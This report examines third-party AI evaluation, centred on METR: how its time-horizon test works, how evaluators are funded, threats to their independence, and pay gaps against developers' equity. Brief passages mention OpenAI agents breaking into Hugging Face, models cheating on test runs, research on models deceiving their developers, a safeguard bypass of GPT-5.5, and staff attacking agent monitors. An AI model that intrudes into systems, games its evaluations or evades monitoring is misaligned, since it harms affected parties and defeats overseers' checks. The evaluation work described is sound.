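# Pay, independence and build-or-buy choices in third-party AI evaluation

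## Who tests frontier AI models, and who pays for the tests?

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of AI models by people who do not work for the company that built them. The models come from frontier developers ("developers" for short), the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. An evaluation is a structured assessment of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. An in-house evaluation is one that the developer's employees design and run. A third-party evaluator is a non-profit, company or government body outside the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims.

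Developers use test results when they decide whether to release a model, and they publish some of the results in a system card, the document that reports a new model's tests and risks. In September 2026 no law required them to let outsiders take part in testing. The European Union's AI Act only recommends it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That month executives of six technology companies pledged at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The pledge followed a series of incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

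The organisations that could take up this work are few and small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that there are a few dozen in the world. METR, one of the most prominent, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Business Standard reported in 2026 that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had said it lacks people more than money, even with advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Developers want to hire many of the same people, so pay affects who tests the models.

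### A test of autonomous software work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, runs a well-known test of how much programming work an AI model can complete without a person directing each step. In one task, the model must write code that processes payments and avoids duplicates when payments arrive at different times, from different time zones and in different currencies. The code must match payments by loose rules, some of which involve several currency conversions. Gary Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the specification is 3,000 words long and that human experts needed 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

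METR measures models against the time humans take to complete the same tasks. For most tasks, it hires skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its interaction with them. Staff adjust this set-up on a small group of practice tasks, then have the model attempt each task in a separate, larger group six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Software scores the results. Staff also look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating, and several reviewers check each suspicious run.

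METR fits a curve to the scores to estimate a model's probability of success on a task from how long the task takes a person. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's "50% time horizon", a measure that METR's researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

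Much of what an evaluator pays for is expert labour. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair and people have to read the doubtful runs. Evaluators also need new tasks over time. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing set, so somebody had to write longer tasks and time skilled people on them.

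Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects the time people take on a task as a measure of how hard it is for a machine. METR cautions that its tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear criteria for success and little need to deal with other people. It also cautions that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

Some other evaluations test whether a model lies or does things nobody assigned to it. Others don't involve testing a model. For example, METR has reviewed chapters of Anthropic's risk reports, and it investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another non-profit.

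### The organisations that evaluate

Developers do a lot of testing themselves. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team does part of this work. Mint's 2024 profile of the team, *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, describes an employee launching a thousand copies of a model with instructions to hack into simulated targets, one of thousands of tests the team ran that October. An in-house team has access to the model from the start, but it works for a company that wants to release the product. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints, a company in a race can easily talk itself into cutting testing "a little bit short".

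Among the outside evaluators, METR, SecureBio and Transluce are non-profits. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, including work that could help someone make a weapon. Transluce researches AI systems. In a project agreed with OpenAI in November 2026, it will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or covertly work against their developers, was until recently a project under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that houses projects without a legal form of their own. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) explains that such a company seeks profit for its investors, but its directors must balance that against a stated public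 mission. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same legal form. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, is also a company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.

Governments have their own evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Both were founded as "AI safety institutes" and later renamed. They were the first two in a network that had grown to ten nations by early 2025.

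### How METR began

Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher. She thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations and expected to be more effective as an outside critic, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Her project began as ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit. By METR's own timeline, ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation, and it took the name METR that December.

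By then METR had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and many people took this for an audit. METR later described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations, and said that nobody should think it had audited either model. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. Its access was too limited as well. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks), and it never had the final version that OpenAI released.

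The distinction still matters because evaluators' work is now much closer to auditing but does not quite amount to it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Their definition requires both to be based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance and place the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest.

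### Four ways to pay, and one in kind

In-house evaluations come out of the developer's budget, like any other part of building a model.

A developer can also pay an outsider a fee. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors cash, credit for using its models, or both. Some decline, and no payment depends on the result, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work, while the non-profits it was discussing similar pilots with would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In its announcement, quoted by CNBC, Anthropic wrote that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

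Donations fund METR, which takes no money from AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024.

Taxes fund the government institutes, which in turn fund some work at other organizations. METR lists the UK AI Security Institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Investors can also fund an evaluator for a while, but they expect a return, so customers eventually have to pay. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of industry-specific work, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026.

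Free use of the models is a payment in kind. Developers charge for their models by the token, a small unit of text, and an evaluation with a thousand long runs uses a great many. METR receives what it calls "significant free tokens" and spends them on research and engineering as well as on evaluations, so the subsidy also supports work well beyond the tests a developer might want. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that the free use and its work with unreleased models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR refuses developers' cash but accepts their tokens, so a donor or a reader of its reports should take the tokens into account.

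### What evaluators depend on developers for

An evaluator is independent if it can choose what to examine, reach a conclusion and publish it without the evaluated developer being able to punish or reward it for the result. This depends only partly on who funds the evaluator, which may also rely on the developer for access, methods or data, and its employees' future jobs. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

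Even when an evaluator's fee does not depend on the result, the client can still decide whether to hire it again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might worry after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" Such a report could also put business other than evaluation at risk. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025 to promote the use of Anthropic's tools in companies, and a harsh finding by Faculty could damage that much larger relationship.

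**Access** is what the developer lets an evaluator see and use: models, training records, internal tools, documents and staff. It also includes the time allowed for testing. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before its release but got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted puts the time often needed at 20 or more. Publicly funded evaluators also face limits on access. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said that it had fixed the fault, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

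Access can also come with conditions on publication. OpenAI's sample contract terms, released in 2025, require assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing and class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Some developers now grant more access. Since October 2026, METR has had six people working inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, with company hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic still decides which outsiders get this level of access.

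A researcher who may one day want to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if her employer has never taken money from the industry. Friendships also matter because the field is small. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that this is hard to avoid because people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

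Even an evaluator that gets everything it asks for may only be checking the developer's work using the developer's data. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it. The experiments needed infrastructure and skills that are rare outside the large developers, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. But the reviewers had no results of their own to compare with OpenAI's.

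OpenAI also counts some tests designed by people it does not employ as a supplement to its own. These include METR's time horizon and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test.

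## How much less do non-profit evaluators pay than AI developers?

METR offers about as much cash as OpenAI for similar work and more than Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, but Anthropic's top salaries are far higher. The big difference is in equity, the shares or rights to shares that employees usually earn over several years. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. As a non-profit, METR has no shares to give. The pay gap is therefore very different for base salary (the fixed yearly cash wage) than for total compensation, which adds bonus, equity and benefits.

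METR is the easiest evaluator to compare with developers because it advertises salary ranges and its US tax filing lists the pay of named staff. Other evaluators may pay quite differently. Apollo Research, now a company, can offer shares, and the British and American government institutes pay salaries from public budgets.

### METR's advertised salaries

In 2024 METR advertised $158,000 to $365,000 a year for a research scientist. It offered $250,000 to $450,000 in late 2025 in *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, and $285,548 to $503,116 in March 2026 in *Member of Technical Staff*. Over about two years the bottom of the range rose by 81% and the top by 38%.

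These jobs were not quite the same, because the March 2026 advertisement replaced several earlier ones, including one for people who would lead a stream of research. Some METR jobs already had high maximum pay in 2024, when METR offered $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers and $209,000 to $555,000 for an evaluation production manager. The clearest change since then is therefore in METR's minimum pay for technical work.

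METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, from August 2026, lists a still higher range of $402,048 to $578,583. These staff will work inside a developer for up to several weeks at a time to investigate incidents, and will attack the systems that monitor its AI agents to test whether those systems can be defeated.

METR promises "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page and offers to match employees' retirement savings up to 8% of salary. In *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, it says that the advertised range is base salary alone and that it would consider paying "much higher" for exceptional researchers.

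### Similar jobs at the developers

The METR job closest to a developer's in-house testing is probably *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, which involves running models on tasks and checking the results. Anthropic has two comparable jobs. The *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* builds and tests autonomous AI systems and develops defences against them, and the *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) works on the safety of models already in use.

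OpenAI's Preparedness team measures dangerous capabilities and designs safeguards. OpenAI offers the same pay for *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, which covers the risks of AI that speeds up its own development, and *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, which covers the use of models for hacking. At Google DeepMind, the *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment* will design ways to measure risk. *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Framework Risk Modelling and Governance* is a more senior post there in the same field.

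| Employer | Job | Date | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Evaluation execution | August 2026 | $286,000–503,000 |
| METR | Cyberforensics | August 2026 | $402,048–578,583 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team engineer | 2026 | $320,000–850,000 |
| Anthropic | Safeguards red team engineer | July 2026 | $320,000 |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement safety researcher | October 2026 | $380,000–500,000 |
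| Google DeepMind | Risk assessment engineer | July 2026 | $174,000–253,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Risk modelling scientist | August 2026 | $207,000–300,000 |

METR's pay range for evaluation execution ends at almost the same figure as OpenAI's, but OpenAI's starts $94,000 higher. The cyberforensics range is above OpenAI's at both ends. Its top figure exceeds the $555,000 base salary that OpenAI offered for a new Head of Preparedness (Shibu, *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000*, 2025).

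Google DeepMind offers much less cash than METR. METR's minimum for evaluation execution is higher than Google DeepMind's maximum for the risk assessment engineer. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* has the same salary range as the risk assessment engineer plus a target bonus of 15%, which brings the cash to only about $291,000 at the top of the range.

The highest advertised salary for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team job is nearly $350,000 above the top of METR's range for evaluation execution, but few hires may earn close to that maximum. The Anthropic range is so wide that, from the advertisement alone, the typical salary could be $350,000 or $700,000. Anthropic's Safeguards job is advertised at a single salary of $320,000, which is in the lower part of METR's range.

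METR's base salaries are therefore competitive, as it claims, with those at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and with Anthropic's except perhaps for the most senior people. They may not stay competitive for long unless METR raises them further. In January, OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) offered $310,000 to $460,000. In May, the self-improvement job paid $295,000 to $445,000, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. METR's top salary was then well above OpenAI's for that job, but by October OpenAI had raised the bottom of the range by $85,000 and the top by $55,000, eliminating most of METR's lead at the top.

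### What METR paid in 2024

What current employees earn can be quite different from an advertised salary range. METR's tax return provides a partial check. Most US non-profits must file a yearly return, Form 990, with the tax authority, and ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* reproduces figures from METR's return for 2024.

METR's return lists eleven paid officers and employees. Six of them also received pay from a related organisation, which is listed in a separate column. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, received $172,737 from METR and $75,637 from the related organisation, or about $248,000 together, so the first column alone leaves out about 30% of her pay. With both columns added, the eleven received between about $145,000 and $268,000, and the median was about $236,000.

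All but one of the eleven were paid less than $261,500, the middle of the range METR advertised that year for a research scientist. The highest-paid, a member of the technical staff, received nearly $100,000 less than the top of that range. This suggests METR's advertised maximums were well above what it usually paid, though the list also includes policy and operations staff, and shows only part of a year's pay for anyone who joined or left during the year.

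The figures are also old. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, and it has since raised much more money and increased its salary ranges. Staff hired in 2026 probably earn more than the people on this list did, but no tax return shows their pay yet.

### How much the developers add in shares

Developers rarely state the value of equity in job advertisements. OpenAI's Preparedness listings include only the words "Offers Equity" after the salary. The best evidence of its value comes from company accounts and employee share sales, and consists mostly of averages.

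OpenAI's average of $1.5 million covers about 4,000 employees. Adjusted for inflation, it is about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public. Hindustan Times, which carried the Wall Street Journal's analysis, reported that OpenAI expected its total stock pay to grow by about $3 billion a year until 2030.

A few very large pay packages can pull up an average like this. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion, or about $11 million each, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. About 75 of them sold the permitted maximum of $30 million each. Together they received roughly a third of the money, which leaves an average of about $8 million for the others. Even that figure is a poor guide to annual pay, because the sellers had built up their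 shares over several years while the price rose. The sale also excluded recent hires, because OpenAI made employees wait two years before they could sell.

OpenAI's staff had another chance to sell shares in August 2026, when the company, then valued at $852 billion, bought back $7 billion of shares from employees (Rahmoune, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*, 2026).

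Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026, including about $1.1 billion in stock, according to company accounts cited in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. At that rate, its roughly 5,300 employees would each receive about $830,000 a year in stock. The rest comes to about $460,000 per employee, but it includes payroll taxes and benefits as well as salaries and bonuses.

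The stock figure is almost certainly too low because it leaves out most of Anthropic's restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares that an employee receives after meeting certain conditions. These RSUs required four years of service for the full grant and also depended on the company's stock market listing, so Anthropic recorded no expense for them before the listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic still had $23.7 billion of RSU expense to record over the coming years, or about $4.5 million per employee based on September's headcount.

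Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each. At that price its employees' combined stake was worth around $232 billion, or about $44 million per employee, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each. If both figures are right, about a ninth of the staff own at least a quarter of the total.

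Anthropic's filing does not disclose what individual employees hold, so outsiders can only estimate how the rest is spread. In Hill's model, about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra puts the number at roughly 2,800, including former employees. Sacra's figure is lower partly because it counts only vested equity, which people have already earned by staying long enough.

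A researcher choosing between METR and Anthropic today should not expect $44 million, because much of that wealth comes from stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed "exercise price", and early employees got very low prices. Anthropic's options granted up to 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, and those granted in 2024 averaged $1.30, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told Reuters that early employees in very junior roles should do better than people who joined in very senior roles just before the listing.

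There is no comparable average for Google DeepMind, but other evidence suggests how it could combine low salaries with high total pay. Longterm Wiki's *AI Paygrades* preserves a copy of a website where people submit their job offers. One of the highest offers on the site, from Google to a research scientist, had a base salary of $200,000 and equity worth $793,000 a year. Across all 170 offers, the median base salary was $160,000 and the median equity grant was $103,750 a year.

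These offers are a weak guide to current pay at frontier developers. They are undated and come from many companies, including Adobe and JPMorgan Chase. Contributors chose to take part, so people who had unusually good offers or were negotiating may be over-represented.

### Two offers with the same salary

A hypothetical example shows how much equity can matter. A researcher has two offers, one from a non-profit evaluator and one from a developer, each with a base salary of $400,000. The developer also offers shares worth $1.6 million on the day of the grant. She earns a quarter of them at the end of each year for four years, so at a constant share price they add $400,000 a year.

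The table shows her yearly compensation before tax, excluding bonuses and benefits. It assumes that any change in the share price happens before she receives her first shares and that the price then stays at its new level. The last column replaces the shares with options to buy the same number of shares at the share price on the day of the grant.

| Share price | Evaluator | Developer, with shares | Developer, with options |
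|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | $400,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| Doubles | $400,000 | $1,200,000 | $800,000 |
| Halves | $400,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |

If the developer grants shares, its offer is worth more than the evaluator's unless the shares become worthless, in which case the two offers are equal. Options are riskier because they pay nothing unless the share price rises, so a developer would probably grant more of them than it would shares.

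Slower changes in the share price matter less. Her compensation with shares would average $1.05 million a year if the price doubled in equal yearly steps over the four years, and $675,000 if it halved in the same way. She would have to stay all four years to get the whole grant.

The grant in this example is smaller than OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million of stock a year. With an average grant, the same researcher would get $1.9 million a year if the stock price stayed flat and $1.15 million if it halved.

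Share prices can realistically rise or fall a lot. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff and other selected shareholders could sell at $25.91 a share, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The listing price seven months later was more than three times as high. But the financial firm Truist studied 32 of the biggest stock market listings and found that more than half of the shares fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year, as reported in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

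Employees cannot always sell their shares before the price falls. Anthropic's rules let staff other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. A careful researcher might therefore value the shares well below their market price. Even if she valued them at half that price, the evaluator would have to offer her $600,000 in cash to match the developer, more than the top of METR's cyberforensics pay range.

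## Why do non-profit evaluators not match developers' pay?

Most of the pay gap exists because developers can pay people in shares, which cost them no cash, whereas a non-profit has to raise the money for everything it pays. US charity law explains very little of the gap. METR's donors could probably fund much higher pay for a few people, though not for the whole staff. Part of the gap also exists because METR, to stay independent, turns down money from the companies it evaluates and from the people who work there.

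### Paying in shares

When Anthropic grants a researcher shares worth $1 million, it spends no cash. Its existing shareholders instead own a slightly smaller part of the company, which they accept because they expect the researcher's work to make it more valuable. If the share price then triples, her grant is worth $3 million, and Anthropic pays nothing more.

METR has no owners who could bear the cost in this way. A US non-profit may not distribute its surplus to insiders, so METR has no shares to give its staff and would have to pay them the equivalent in cash. For 35 people, about the size of METR's staff earlier in 2026, matching OpenAI's average stock pay of $1.5 million would cost $52.5 million a year, compared with METR's total spending of $8.2 million in 2024.

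A non-profit could tie bonuses to the developers' share prices, but its staff would then gain financially whenever the companies they evaluate did well, which would defeat much of the purpose of an outside evaluator.

Shares also put the risk on the employees. If a developer's share price halves, its staff earn less in total but its cash costs stay the same. A non-profit that promised very high salaries and then lost a large donor would have to cut pay or dismiss people.

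### What charity law allows

US charities have to keep pay "reasonable", which federal tax rules define as what similar organisations would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. If a charity pays more than that to someone with substantial influence over it, such as its chief executive, that person owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if they don't correct the overpayment in time. Managers who knowingly approved the payment can also owe tax.

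The rule probably does little to hold down METR's salaries, because a charity can compare its pay with that of companies. If board members without a conflict of interest set the pay, use data on comparable jobs and record their reasons at the time, the tax authority has to show that the amount is unreasonable. For a research engineer at METR, the data could include what OpenAI and Anthropic offer for nearly the same work. It would be harder to justify matching the large gains early employees made when share prices rose, since no employer had promised them those sums.

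Non-profits also owe a 21% tax on any employee's pay above $1 million a year. The tax used to cover only a few top earners, but Congress extended it to all employees from 2026. If METR paid a researcher $1.9 million, equivalent to a $400,000 salary plus OpenAI's average stock pay, it would owe another $189,000. That adds about 10% to the cost, so the tax would not stop a non-profit that could afford the $1.9 million.

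### Large donations, but not every year

METR's fundraising has grown quickly. In October 2024, its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $17 million for METR, part of roughly $38 million for a joint project with RAND, a non-profit research institute, to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. The commitments of about $71 million from 2026 are about four times METR's $17 million share.

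The developers are so much bigger than METR that its growth, though not slow, hardly matters. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent an average of more than $71 million on its staff every four days.

Donations are also hard to rely on. Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, so it must have paid for almost all of this from savings. Figures for a single year can mislead, because a non-profit may record a large grant in one year and spend it over several. Still, a board with such uneven income has good reason not to commit to higher salaries, which it would have to pay every year.

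Part of the danger is that AI safety funding comes from so few donors. According to the article, one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), provides roughly 30 to 40% of traceable AI safety funding. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. METR has raised money from a wider range of donors. It lists supporters such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, so losing one should do less damage.

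### People who accept less

Some people will take lower pay for work they value. Anne Preston (1989), in *The Nonprofit Worker in a For-Profit World*, described this as donated labour, because an employee who accepts less than she could earn elsewhere is in effect giving the difference to the cause. Preston found that managers and professionals at US non-profits earned less than similar people at companies, and argued that donated labour explained the gap.

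Later evidence is less clear. In *Whither the Nonprofit Wage Differential?* (2001), Laura Leete used the much larger sample of the 1990 census to compare the pay of people in the same detailed occupations and industries. She found no general pay gap between non-profits and companies, though some industries had one. Some of the apparent non-profit discount may therefore come from comparing different jobs.

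Robert Frank (1996), in *What Price the Moral High Ground?*, argued that employers have to pay extra for work that people think is morally doubtful. He asked Cornell University students to choose between hypothetical jobs with the same pay and conditions. Nearly nine in ten preferred writing advertisements for the American Cancer Society to writing them for Camel cigarettes, and on average these students wanted about $24,000 a year more to take the Camel job. Students' answers about hypothetical jobs are weak evidence of what they would accept in real ones, but it is plausible that people want more pay for work they find morally doubtful.

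METR seems to benefit from this kind of motivation. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits both donors and "strong interest from candidates" for its recent hires. The hires included people from top PhD programmes, contractors who became full-time staff and an experienced chief operating officer.

But the pay cut METR needs people to accept can be far larger than the gaps economists usually find between non-profits and companies. Someone who takes $400,000 instead of $1.9 million gives up almost 80% of her pay. Frank's argument also works only if the better-paid job seems morally worse, and many safety researchers don't see a job at Anthropic that way. They may think they can reduce the risks more by working there.

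Developers' employees can also donate their shares. Anthropic has matched its early employees' charitable gifts of equity three to one, on up to half of their holdings, and later employees' gifts one to one, on up to a quarter. A researcher who planned to donate most of the extra money might take the developer's job for altruistic reasons. METR can expect people to accept lower pay only if they think their work there would do more good than a developer's job and the donations together.

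### The money METR refuses

METR could close some of the pay gap if it took the industry's money. It refuses money from the companies themselves, but in 2025 it was still open to gifts from their individual employees. Its donation appeal, *FYI*, excluded senior decision-makers and limited such gifts to less than half of METR's funding. METR no longer accepts these gifts, and says in *Why donate?* that it cannot take any "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

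The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy Americans often give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that makes the grants its donor recommends. The charity legally owns the money, so without those words an Anthropic employee could recommend a grant to METR and argue that the gift was not hers.

The rule may cost METR a lot of money. If Anthropic's employees gave away 1% of their shares, the gifts would be worth about $2.3 billion at the listing price, more than 30 times METR's recent commitments. Most of that would go to other causes, and employees can't yet sell all their shares. But they are unusually likely to know METR's work and think it important.

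They are awkward donors for the same reason. A bad report from METR could reduce the value of the shares an employee planned to give. Under the old limit, such donors could have supplied nearly half of METR's budget. If a harsh report had offended them, METR might have had to dismiss staff.

METR can still receive some money linked to the industry. If an employee gives to a pooled fund whose managers later choose METR, the gift is arguably not at her direction. Some of METR's donors also follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as one of that fund's backers, and reports that he led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. The wording on the donation page does not cover Tallinn, because he is an investor and not an employee. This connection is much weaker than a direct gift from Anthropic's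 staff, but it means that METR's funding is not entirely separate from the companies' success.

METR still accepts free tokens from developers. It can't pay salaries with them, but they free up cash for salaries whenever METR would otherwise have bought the same computing.

Barnes, METR's founder, also gave up any later gains on her OpenAI shares. She has written that she sold them all to minimise any real or perceived conflict of interest with METR's work.

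### Should safety staff hold their employer's shares?

Employees who test a developer's models usually own shares in the company, and researchers who care about AI safety disagree about whether these employees should.

Critics worry about employees who own shares in the developer and whose findings could delay a release. An employee who reports that a model is unsafe might lose millions if the share price falls. Evidence about the risks of AI seldom forces one conclusion, so even an honest person could talk herself into the more profitable one without noticing. Critics are therefore not much reassured when employees say that they never think about their shares at work.

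Some Anthropic employees who hold equity admit that they are biased, but think their friends, colleagues and secure, high-status jobs affect their judgement far more than their shares do. Some have promised large parts of their equity to charity and believe that the good it can do outweighs the risk. Money also makes it easier to resign in protest. An employee who calls for an expensive delay may be more persuasive if her colleagues know that she would lose money too.

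The critics reply that a second source of bias is a reason to deal with both. A promise to give shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict, since a donor who wants to give away as much as possible still wants the share price to rise. One employee argues in his defence that his own shares hardly change his incentives, because his colleagues hold far more equity and would give it to similar causes. But if so, he has a reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially whether or not he owns any shares.

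Another objection is that if only safety staff gave up equity, they would earn much less than the colleagues who make models more capable, so researchers who care about both safety and money might choose the other work. A developer could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash. Anthropic records roughly $830,000 of stock expense per employee, so replacing it for a hypothetical safety team of 100 would cost about $83 million a year, little more than 1% of what the company spends on staff. The true cost would be higher because the recorded expense is too low, but still small for a company of this size.

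Cash seems better for anyone whose findings could delay a release. Most arguments for equity are arguments for high pay in any form, since an employee can also give cash to charity, live on it after resigning, or compare it with what her colleagues earn. Only the argument about persuading colleagues depends on shares, and it is of little use to outsiders, who often dismiss a company's warnings about its own products as marketing.

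Paying a developer's employees in cash instead of equity would not make them independent, because the developer would still decide their pay and promotion. METR's staff have no stake in the developers' success, and developers don't decide their pay or promotion, so their conclusions are more credible. If METR could give its staff such a stake, they would be better paid but their evaluations would be less credible.

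### Is METR short of money or people?

Barnes's public statements about whether money limits METR's hiring seem to have changed. METR wrote in its 2025 appeal that its recruiting was "to some degree, constrained by our fundraising", especially because developers' pay was "skyrocketing". In 2026, when METR had around 35 employees, she told Business Insider that the problem was talent and not money, in an interview relayed by Business Standard.

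The two statements differ less than they seem to, because the 2025 appeal already named hiring excellent researchers and engineers as METR's "central constraint" and gave money as one reason hiring was hard. METR then raised more money. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* reports that the $71 million is meant to expand the team and its research. Business Standard adds that METR plans to use it for work on monitoring systems, AI incidents and AI that improves itself, among other things.

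At $503,000 a year each, the top of METR's main advertised range, $71 million would cover the salaries of 35 people for about four years, not counting taxes, benefits and computing. At $1.9 million each, it would cover them for about one year. METR can therefore have plenty of money to hire more people at its own salaries but far too little to match developers' total pay.

The shortage of people is therefore partly a shortage of money. Some of the researchers METR can't find at $503,000 would presumably join for three times as much. METR has moved a little in this direction by setting a higher pay range for cyberforensics and offering to pay exceptional researchers more than it advertises.

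METR could not easily restrict developer-level pay to new recruits. Suppose it had 35 employees on $400,000 each and could attract five more only at $800,000. Their salaries would cost $4 million a year. If the existing staff then secured the same pay, METR would have to find another $14 million a year, and each new employee would in effect cost $3.6 million a year. An employer in this position might sensibly leave jobs unfilled even when it had money in the bank.

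Higher pay would solve only part of the hiring problem. Few people have the necessary skills, and if METR hired them away from Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute, the total number of evaluators would not increase. Recruiting also takes up existing staff's time. METR may ask candidates to complete a coding test, a take-home task, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. Staff have to design and assess all of these, then supervise the new hires.

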